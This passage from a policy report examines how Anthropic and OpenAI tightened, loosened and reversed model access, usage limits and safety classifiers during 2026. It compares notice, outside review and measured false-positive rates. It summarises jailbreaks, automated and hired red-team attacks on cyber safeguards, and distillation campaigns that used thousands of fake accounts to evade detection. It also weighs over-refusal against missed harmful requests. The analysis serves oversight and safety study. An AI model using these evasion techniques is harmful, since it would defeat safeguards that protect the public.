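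The order's breadth caused much of the disruption. A provider that already knew its customers' nationalities could have kept serving Americans, but Anthropic didn't know them, so it had to either break the order or cut everyone off. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The firm advises companies to look for internal tools that might call the withdrawn models without anyone realising, especially tools that switch automatically to the newest model. It also warns that moving the work to another model might require them to recheck customer commitments and sector rules.

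Two days after the ban began, more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift it. They argued in a letter that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also quotes an anonymous cyber lawyer who feared that AI companies would stop cooperating voluntarily with government testing if the results could lead to sudden orders. The executives' companies stood to gain from access, so their letter is better evidence of how the withdrawal affected customers than of how dangerous the models were.

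### The return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the public version, but came back first, presumably because Anthropic knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier aimed at the Amazon technique. Customers had gone without it for 19 days, and those who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait a little longer.

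Anthropic also promised on 30 June to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they could test both before release. This would help officials learn about a model's weaknesses before the public depends on it. But Anthropic described no procedure for challenging another sudden order.

Fable 5's return started a separate dispute over who could use it without paying extra. Anthropic included it in most paid plans for up to half of the weekly limit, but only until 7 July. After that, subscribers would have to buy credits at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic had promised two weeks of access at launch, as Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) points out. Subscribers complained, and Anthropic extended access to 12 July. Android Authority reported the extension less than two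 hours before the original cut-off.

Anthropic extended the date again, to 19 July. From 20 July it kept Fable 5 in the Max and Team Premium plans, still capped at half of the weekly limit, although it had planned to remove the model from all subscriptions. Pro and Team Standard subscribers received a single $100 credit, enough for at most two million tokens of output. Anthropic said that demand had been hard to manage. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* suggested that competition may also have played a part, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed similarly at a third of the cost.

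The Decoder also expected the promotion that raised weekly limits by 50% to end on 20 July, which would have cut everyone's allowance by a third. Anthropic's help page, *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, originally gave 19 July as the last day, but Anthropic later moved the end to 31 August and changed the page's title to match. Because companies edit help pages in place, anyone reconstructing what subscribers knew on a given day needs saved copies.

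### Biology safeguards and stored data

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August, about two months after launch, and announced the change the same day. The new classifier still rerouted work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic promised separate access for professional biologists. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards for them.

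This loosening had clear safety implications because, by Anthropic's own assessment, Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but it chose the experts it consulted, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Readers can follow its reasoning in the long explanation it published, but they can't check whether the classifier now misses more dangerous requests than before.

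The data-retention rule took longer to change. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 19 August that it was testing a way to detect patterns of misuse without keeping customers' data. On 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced its own alternative, customer-held storage called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

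Under the new arrangement, Anthropic sends any warnings of misuse to the customer, whose own staff can investigate them. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the work took hundreds of hours. The Stack stresses that monitoring remains mandatory. However, Anthropic now relies more on the customer to act on a warning that one of its employees or agents may be misusing the model.

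The new system was not ready on 1 September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, an exception that would end once the system was ready. For those customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up a safeguard it had defended as necessary. It may have judged that banks and similar firms posed little risk.

### OpenAI's new tiers and lost access

In August, OpenAI reorganised its cyber programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, days after delaying its next model, Astra, because Astra's hacking abilities had reached the critical level in tests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* argues that defenders need advanced tools before attackers use AI on a large scale. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that Red came with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI rated "High", one level below critical. Only Red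 made much difference for the most advanced tasks, since the Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered barely more of these requests than the ordinary version in OpenAI's tests.

Some Blue members lost their access soon afterwards. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user reported that it had vanished on 19 August although nothing about the account had changed, and another reported losing it a day after receiving a welcome email. In an August version of the programme's help page, OpenAI apologised for an error, apparently the same problem, and told the people affected to apply again. It said it would assess them under its current requirements and did not guarantee that they would regain access.

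In July OpenAI also announced that individual members would need a physical security key by 1 September or return to standard access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. It later extended the deadline for existing members to 1 October. The requirement makes it harder for an attacker to steal an account with relaxed safeguards. The extra month gave members more time to buy and set up a key, but it also left accounts without one easier to steal for longer.

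OpenAI released Astra in stages. It gave a limited set of organisations access on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. The public version refused advanced cyber requests. A staged release is easier to correct than a release to everyone at once, because the company can stop expanding access without taking the model from people who already use it.

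### A rise that was also a cut

On 29 August, two days before the weekly-limit promotion was due to end, Anthropic announced a permanent 25% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits from 14 September and extended the promotion until then. It acknowledged in the same announcement that the new limits would be 17% lower than those under the promotion. Reece (2026), a software developer who reproduced the announcement on his blog, had to read it several times before he realised it was bad news.

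Both percentages are correct. If the weekly limit before 13 May was 100 units, the promotion raised it to 150 and the September change set it at 125. The new limit was 25% higher than the original, but about 17% lower than what subscribers had the day before. It was still higher than the 100 units Anthropic had promised in August to return to at the end of the month.

The fairest comparison depends on what subscribers had reason to expect. The promotion was always temporary, but Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* counts four extensions over the summer and argues that they made the higher limit feel normal. Someone who subscribed in June had never had the old limit, so they experienced only a cut. Subscribers had 16 days' notice, and the announcement gave no reason for the new limit beyond a promise of "exciting changes".

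### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI gave much longer notice when it decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had bought in August. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. On 28 August, OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, 76 days away, which was the maximum notice under the contract. It said Cursor would get no new models before then.

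OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives distrust as the reason for the decision. OpenAI accused Twitter of breaking its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI added that the approaching release of Astra made it more important to know that customers would follow its terms. The decision also hurt a direct competitor's product, so safety concerns and commercial rivalry both favored it.

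Cursor had alternatives to OpenAI's models, which its chief executive, Michael Truell, said made up about 5% of user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. A programming tool built on a single provider would have been in a much weaker position.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement expands access to Astra and includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose its financial terms.

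Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain its change of mind and revealed almost nothing about the protections. Those protections may have resolved OpenAI's original concern. OpenAI may also have wanted the revenue before its planned stock market listing, a possibility that Clubic attributes to TechCrunch. Whatever the reason, the long notice left time to negotiate, but developers who had already moved to another model did so unnecessarily.

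### GPT-6.2 and the newest cyber models

OpenAI made relaxed safeguards harder to get with GPT-6.2, released in November. Blue members had them on GPT-6 Sol wherever they worked, but on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol only inside an organisation that OpenAI had approved for Red. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue no longer provides them, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* confirms, and the user needs Red for the request itself.

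Individuals cannot apply for Red, so an independent security researcher gets standard safeguards on the newer models. OpenAI did not reduce access to the older models, so nobody received notice of a reduction. OpenAI states the new rule on its help page without explaining it, but the obvious reason is that more capable models can do more damage.

Approved organisations, meanwhile, were getting stronger tools. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, and its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that it went first to a few approved customers because of fears that attackers could misuse it. On 2 December, OpenAI promised eligible customers early access to GPT-6.2 Cyber. ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026) adds that OpenAI would fund up to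 $25 million in cloud credits for cyber work in essential services. By the end of the year, the gap between what OpenAI offered approved organisations and individuals had widened.

### The cases compared

In the table, an outside reviewer is anyone outside the company who examined or ordered the change, and "none" means that no such reviewer is publicly known. Dates are in 2026 unless another year is shown.

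| Change | Direction | Stated reason | Notice | Duration | Outside reviewer | Explained publicly | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025: weekly limits on Claude plans | Tightening | Constant use, account sharing | One month | Ongoing | None | Yes | No |
| Mar: Claude's peak-hours reduction | Tightening | Peak demand | None | Until May | None | After complaints | Yes |
| May: Claude Code weekly limits up 50% | Loosening | Promotion | None | Four months | None | Yes | Partly, in September |
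| Apr–Dec: OpenAI's wider cyber access | Loosening | Helping defenders | Varied | Ongoing | None | Yes | No |
| June: Fable 5's hidden AI-research safeguard | Tightening | Not helping those who break its terms | System card only | Days | None | Yes | Made visible, but kept |
| June: 30-day data retention | Tightening | Detecting misuse | Took effect at launch | Until replaced | None | Yes | Partly |
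| June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | Tightening | Government order | None | 19 days for Fable 5 | US government | By Anthropic | Yes |
| July: Fable 5's new cyber classifier | Tightening | Jailbreak | One day | No end date | Government testers | Yes | No |
| July: Fable 5 removed from cheaper plans | Tightening | Capacity | One week, then extended | Ongoing | None | Yes | Planned removal dropped for costlier plans |
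| Aug: Fable 5's biology safeguards | Loosening | False positives | None | No end date | Invited experts | Yes | No |
| Aug: Blue members lose access | Tightening | OpenAI's error | None | Until reapproved | None | Afterwards | Only by reapplying |
| Sept: customers may hold their own data | Loosening | Customers' privacy needs | Phased | Ongoing | Customers consulted | Yes | No |
| Sept: new weekly limits in Claude Code | 25% up on April, 17% down on August | None given | 16 days | Permanent | None | Figures only | No |
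| Oct: security keys for individual cyber members | Tightening | Account security | Two months or more | Permanent | None | Yes | Deadline moved by a month |
| Nov: GPT-6.2's stricter defaults | Tightening for Blue | None given | None known | No end date | None | Rule only | No |
| Nov: Cursor cut-off | Tightening | Distrust of SpaceX | 76 days | Never took effect | None | Yes, except the reversal | Yes |

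Providers did not consistently give more notice for less urgent changes. Anthropic had good reason to deploy the July classifier quickly, since advance warning would have given attackers time to exploit the jailbreak. The peak-hours reduction in March posed no such risk, yet subscribers heard nothing until they complained. The longest notice, for Cursor, was the only one in the table that followed a limit in a negotiated contract.

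Outside review was rare and mostly limited to the June withdrawal and the return of Fable 5. For almost every other change, the company that wanted the change also judged whether it was justified. The consultation on data storage was more extensive, but the customers who took part were defending their own interests and had no reason to ask whether the new system would also protect everyone else.

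Companies often reversed their changes, and several reversals followed protests. Large customers and well-known critics seem to have had more influence than individual users. For example, banks helped to redesign the data rule, while Blue members who lost access through OpenAI's error had to reapply. A reversal does not prove that the original decision was wrong, because a company can abandon a useful safeguard when its customers dislike it. The public would find it hard to distinguish that from the correction of a mistake.

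The companies set end dates mainly for extra access, and often moved those dates. Anthropic extended its weekly-limit promotion four times and Fable 5's availability in the cheaper plans at least twice. None of the safety restrictions in the table had an announced end date. Anthropic said it would keep refining the July classifier but did not say by when, and OpenAI has set no date for reconsidering GPT-6.2's defaults. Neither company therefore has a deadline for showing that these restrictions, which can block security researchers' work, are still needed.

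## Measurements of what limits and safeguards do

To justify keeping a restriction on a released model, a company would have to show how many dangerous requests the restriction stops and how much harmless work it blocks. Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures of both kinds in 2026, nearly all from tests they ran themselves or paid others to run. The tests count blocked requests, refusals and simulated attacks, but none measures real-world harm. A user blocked on one model may also get the same help from another.

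### Thresholds and safety margins

A student revising for an exam and a person planning an attack can ask nearly the same question, so setting a classifier to miss fewer harmful requests makes it block more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these a safety margin. The margin protects against small jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model.

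Because harmful requests are rare, most blocked requests can be harmless even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose a model receives a million requests in a day and 100 of them are harmful. The table compares four imaginary classifiers, and all its numbers are invented.

| Invented classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocks |
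|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 99.1% |
| Stricter threshold | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 99.8% |
| More precise | 95 | 5 | 1,500 | 94.0% |
| Leaky | 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 96.8% |

The original classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. Because there are almost 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, it blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. The stricter threshold catches four more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. That could be worth it if a missed request might help someone start an epidemic, but probably not if it would help them write spam.

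The more precise classifier reduces total blocks by 84% compared with the original. The leaky one reduces them by 85% but misses ten times as many harmful requests. Telling the two apart requires testing each on requests already known to be harmful.

### Fable 5's early classifiers

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief treated this as a false-positive rate and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards much more often in his team's tests. Anthropic's figure includes every trigger, justified or not, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The two claims are compatible because the figure averages over all users, including the many who never ask about security, and a team that works on software vulnerabilities would expect a far higher rate.

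Blocking requests can also lead customers to use other providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. Perla may gain when customers use several models, and his remark is an impression rather than a count. If he is right, some requests that Anthropic blocks end up with providers whose safeguards may be weaker.

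The classifier that Anthropic added after the June withdrawal had a 99% success rate against one known technique. That rate is little evidence of how well it works against techniques that nobody had reported. Anthropic classed the behaviour that the technique unlocked as routine defensive work within its safety margin, so the figure measures a benefit that Anthropic considered small. Anthropic gave no figure for how much the classifier hindered ordinary programmers.

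Earlier testing by governments is a reason to be cautious about a company's own results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers before and after release, including universal jailbreaks. One discovery led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. The testers had unusually deep access, including to models without safeguards and the classifiers' live scores, and Anthropic says this access helped them find more weaknesses. The account gives no rates, so readers cannot tell how much safer the repairs made the models.

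### The August biology update

Anthropic has described the 85% improvement in its biology safeguards in two ways. In August it reported 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure would include justified fallbacks and professional research, which the September figure excludes. The September description fits better with Anthropic's statement that research questions still go to a weaker model.

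In the main text of the August announcement, Anthropic gives no rate of missed harmful requests and says only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on them. The launch classifier was so broad that Anthropic could plausibly have allowed many questions about symptoms and homework without letting anything dangerous through. But biology is where a single missed request could do the most damage, and "generally" could describe a classifier that misses one harmful request in a thousand or one in ten.

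### Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards

Anthropic claims in one passage that the cybersecurity safeguards released with Fable 5.1 in September produce 60% fewer false positives, and in another that they intervene around 60% less often per Claude Code session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. Allowing these requests reduces interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic does not say how much of the 60% came from the policy change.

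Anthropic's definition of a false positive also varies. In August the company counted harmless requests blocked by the safety margin. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 counts only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which seems to exclude requests blocked by a deliberate margin. If the "previous safeguards" used as the baseline include the classifier added after the June withdrawal, part of the improvement only reversed the extra false positives which that classifier had caused.

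The system card reports how the new safeguards handled harmful requests, which the main text of the biology announcement does not. Anthropic ran the classifiers on examples of harmful cyber activity and found that they "fully saturate" the test, meaning that they flagged practically everything in it. This is good evidence against the worst explanation, that Anthropic had made the classifiers more lenient across the board. But the test follows Anthropic's current policy, so letting through a search for vulnerabilities in source code presumably no longer counts as a miss, whoever asks for it. Anthropic allows such searches because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not, although attackers can also read the code of open-source software.

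To measure blocked defensive work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5. This test is more informative than one with invented prompts because it uses real traffic, but it depends on the language model classifying the sessions correctly. A separate test of vulnerability searches used only traffic that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, so it excluded any requests the monitoring missed.

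Anthropic kept a wide margin partly because a harmful request that its safeguards miss can now do more harm. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The trials were run without some of the browser's defences, so the results overstate what either model could do to an ordinary user. Still, a miss rate that was tolerable for Opus 5 may be too high for a model that succeeded in nearly every trial.

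### Attacks on the new safeguards

Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1's safeguards hold up against someone who adapts to them, which a fixed set of harmful examples cannot measure. An automated attacker tried to get the model's help with tasks such as deploying ransomware in a closed environment. The attacker could call the model up to 400 times and learned which requests the safeguards had blocked. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

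Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits. It never obtained a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, it obtained a working exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, which would make these cases less worrying, but it does not present this as a test result. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

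Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could have good or bad uses. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. No successes in 100 attempts is a strong result, but it is statistically consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

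These tests support Anthropic's claim that it loosened the cybersecurity safeguards without making them much easier to defeat. However, a criminal group or a government could spend much longer than 74 hours trying to defeat them, and all three firms tested at Anthropic's request.

### What safeguards cost the same model

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them is more direct. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When Fable's classifiers flagged a cybersecurity task in this test, Claude Opus 4.8 finished it. The safeguards probably explain most of the gap of about five points, and chance the rest. The comparison covers tasks on which a model works alone for a long time, and users would not notice a difference on simple requests, such as asking for a recipe.

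The system card also reports the effect of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before a conversation. Anthropic ran harmful prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas, first through the API without a system prompt and then in its own app with one. It did the same with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Anthropic left the classifiers out of all these tests.

| Fable 5.1's responses | API, no system prompt | Claude app, with system prompt |
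|---|---|---|
| Gave no harmful help on harmful prompts | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refused harmless prompts | 0% | 0.34% |

The instructions cut harmful answers from about 53 to 5 in every 1,000 harmful prompts, but also caused the model to refuse about three in every 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were replies about illegal drugs that discouraged their use but gave practical details. Few other results from 2026 include figures for both effects. The safeguard is text that a provider can edit in minutes, and a business that uses the API has to write its own.

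### OpenAI's refusal boundaries

OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and also uses separate classifiers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests contain only requests that OpenAI wants refused, so a model that declined every security question would score 100%.

Resistance to jailbreaks got worse in testing with GPT-6.2, and OpenAI responded by adjusting the boundary for high-risk requests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's account in his newsletter thezvi, says the adjustment partly made up for the decline. He praises OpenAI for reporting the problem plainly.

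The statement about the adjustment gives no figure for how much permitted security work the new boundary also blocks. Daybreak Blue members, who have no relaxed safeguards on GPT-6.2, may have lost little on the most advanced tasks, because Blue had barely helped with those in OpenAI's August tests. But those tests used an older model and did not cover everyday defensive work, which is Blue's main purpose.

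Outsiders would also struggle to measure the boundary because it varies between users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can be made cautious about a wider range of requests with both good and bad uses when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher testing from an ordinary account would not see how the model responds to flagged users. If OpenAI flagged the researcher for asking many suspicious questions, the boundary might move during the test.

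In AISI's latest test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI tested the model without the public version's protections against cyberattacks, so the result measures what the model can do without those safeguards, not how well the safeguards work.

### Usage limits and rate caps

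Evidence on whether usage limits slow misuse is more indirect. In AISI's test, the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in tokens, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. A cap low enough to stop one such attack would also stop many programmers who leave an agent working overnight. A higher cap could still restrict how many networks one account attacks in a month, which matters more against a criminal looking for any weak target than against an attacker who has chosen one hospital.

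Attackers can also use more than one account. The best-documented example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic has described three campaigns that used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to reach Claude at scale while avoiding detection. It says such operations often involve thousands of fake accounts.

Using many accounts weakens a per-account limit. In a hypothetical case where a cap allows each account 1,000 requests a week, a copier with 5,000 accounts can send five million. If the provider halves the cap, the copier must open another 5,000 accounts or take twice as long to send the same number. How much this hinders the copier depends on the price of an account, which is low if opening one takes only an email address and a stolen card, and much higher if the provider checks identity documents. A usage limit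 is therefore more useful against misuse when the provider also verifies its customers.

The campaigns show that copiers can get large amounts of output from a service with per-account limits, but not how much more they would have taken without the limits. The extra accounts also helped hide the copying, so the copiers may not have opened them mainly to avoid the limits.

Anthropic's countermeasures in Fable 5.1 included more than usage limits. For API accounts opened on or after 1 September, it removed a feature for editing past conversations, which copiers had exploited. Existing accounts keep the feature until Anthropic releases its next models. This gives the few affected customers time to adjust their software, but copiers with older accounts can still use the feature. Anthropic gives no figure for how much the change slows copying.

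Anthropic allowed its automated attacker 400 calls against Fable 5.1. Repeating the attacks with 50 calls and then with 4,000 would measure a limit's effect more directly, by showing how quickly success rises with the number of attempts and so how much protection a cap adds. If the attacker did no better with 4,000 calls than with 50, Anthropic could raise its limits with little effect on this kind of misuse. If success rose steeply, doubling a customer's allowance would also weaken a safeguard.

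## Arguments and models on how much discretion to leave

A provider that changes a safeguard usually knows more about the threat than anyone who might check its decision, but it also has more money at stake. People disagree about how much discretion it should have mostly because they weigh these two facts differently. Some would let the provider act as it sees fit. Others want it to publish rules and follow them, or want an outside body that can review and stop changes.

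### Freedom to act

The argument for leaving providers free to change access is that they may have to act quickly on information that wasn't available when the rules were written. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented company whose filters have prevented misuse of its model for six months. Then the weights of another company's model leak, and attackers use that model to write prompts that get past the filters faster than the company can repair them. Its model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the model available to customers it has already vetted, but realises that attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so it shuts everyone out. A rule written a month earlier might well have required it to keep serving trusted customers, which would have been a mistake in this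 case.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, makes a similar argument about loosening safeguards in *What Should Be Done*, which he wrote in June 2026, shortly before he was due to join OpenAI. He disagreed strongly with some of Fable 5's safeguards but thought Anthropic was probably right to start cautiously. He expected large-scale use to let the company make the safeguards less obstructive but no less safe. In his view, nobody can work out good safeguards by thought alone, just as nobody could have designed the cybersecurity industry when software was new. A company that needed permission for every adjustment would learn more slowly.

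The main objection to leaving providers discretion is that it is hard to keep revenue from influencing their judgement. Kembery and Reed (2024) point out in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that the same way of offering a model can attract more paying customers and make malicious users more capable. Most of the harm falls on people other than the company collecting the revenue. Commercial pressure can also delay restrictions, since a careful company that shuts its model down may lose customers to a careless one.

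A defender of discretion can reply that something should offset this pressure, and that slower decisions would not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives to support companies that restrict access. The reply is convincing for emergency restrictions, where hours matter, but weaker for loosening restrictions, because the provider profits from the change and a short delay usually does less damage.

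### Rules published in advance

Kembery and Reed want each company to publish a "Responsible Access Policy". The company would test what different groups, such as academic researchers or the general public, could do with each form of access. It would then state its conditions for granting or revoking that access, how strong the evidence must be and who is accountable for the decision. When it announced a decision, it could also say what would lead it to change that decision. Daybreak Blue members, for example, who get only standard safeguards on GPT-6.2, would then know what might restore the relaxed ones.

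Some of the best evidence that published rules can change a company's behaviour comes from Holden Karnofsky, a critic of rigid rules who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The rewrite dropped several firm commitments, but his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the old policy with making Claude harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. The written commitment gave a shared goal to the many teams this work needed, which had other priorities. Engineers had to build classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with complaints about false positives and decided which customers to exempt. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is unsure whether the result justified the effort, but he has little reason to exaggerate the merits of a policy he wanted to replace.

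Karnofsky objects to firm commitments about a future that nobody can predict. If a company guesses wrong, its own rule makes the right decision harder, and its staff may follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed attackers once the models reached certain capabilities, which its leaders thought could happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet that standard in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another problem, which Anthropic itself raised. Crossing a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

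A company can also abandon rules it wrote for itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic gave up, among other things, a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's reason was that a unilateral commitment would not make the world safer while competitors carried on. That may be true, but competitors often will carry on, so the same reason could excuse a company from many of its promises.

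These difficulties are much smaller for promises about procedure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company described its early safety levels in detail but left later ones open because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. Anthropic does not face that problem when deciding how many days' notice to give before cutting a weekly limit, or when to reconsider a new classifier. Such promises are also easy to keep, so the company would have less reason to abandon them under pressure.

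Published rules limit a provider's discretion only over the decisions they cover. In August 2026, three days after delaying Astra over its hacking abilities, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less. In OpenAI's test of advanced cyber requests, it completed 95.0%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* argues that the two decisions were consistent because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is, not who gets to use it. This is slightly too strong, since the framework counts identity checks among its safeguards. But Kembery and Reed complained in 2024 that the framework reserved dangerous models for trusted parties without saying how to decide who qualified, and OpenAI now puts those criteria on a help page instead of in the framework.

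### Outside review

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that their own policies are not enough. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for harmonised laws and lasting institutions. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) describes an agency that could fine developers, stop them from deploying further models and, in extreme cases, make them restrict models already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to limit this agency. It could be allowed to act only on specified violations, such as a missing report or a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Its own opinion of the risk would not be enough. It might also have to ask a court for any remedy. In an emergency, a restriction could begin before the court ruled, but it would end after a set period unless the court upheld it. Anthropic offers these as options that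 lawmakers could combine, so it has not committed to accepting any particular version.

The proposal covers new models better than changes to old ones. It would require a system card when a company deploys a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability. A company that loosened the classifier on a model it already sold could argue that it had not deployed anything, and wait to disclose the change until its next six-monthly risk report.

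Other supporters of outside control worry about economic power. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) shows that a few companies dominate several layers of the AI supply chain and argues for using antimonopoly law, including tools from utility regulation. An earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warns that such concentration can harm users and national security as well as competition.

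Utility law often requires a company to serve similar customers on similar terms. Such a duty would make it harder for an AI provider to cut off a competitor, which safety rules alone would not prevent. It would need an exception for differences in risk, because an access tier for vetted security firms deliberately treats customers differently. That exception would give providers a reason to present commercial decisions as safety decisions, and someone would have to tell them apart.

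Opponents of outside control found much to criticise in the US government's interventions in June 2026. Ball complained that nobody, including the government, knew what standard a model had to meet, and predicted that officials without a standard would always refuse permission. The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) quotes John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE, who asked what factors officials were using and argued that people who develop and use AI keep their constitutional right to share and receive information. Before the June orders, the policy analyst Neil Chilson had warned that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders, as Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* reports. RUSI adds that governments can more easily pressure a company that negotiates its terms alone than one that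 can point to a shared standard.

Most of these complaints concern review without rules, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes rules that would answer many of them. The government would publish its criteria, including how it distinguishes a fault that a company can fix from a national emergency, and would set a notice period and an appeal process. Before ordering a company to suspend a public model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. In June, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and it says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

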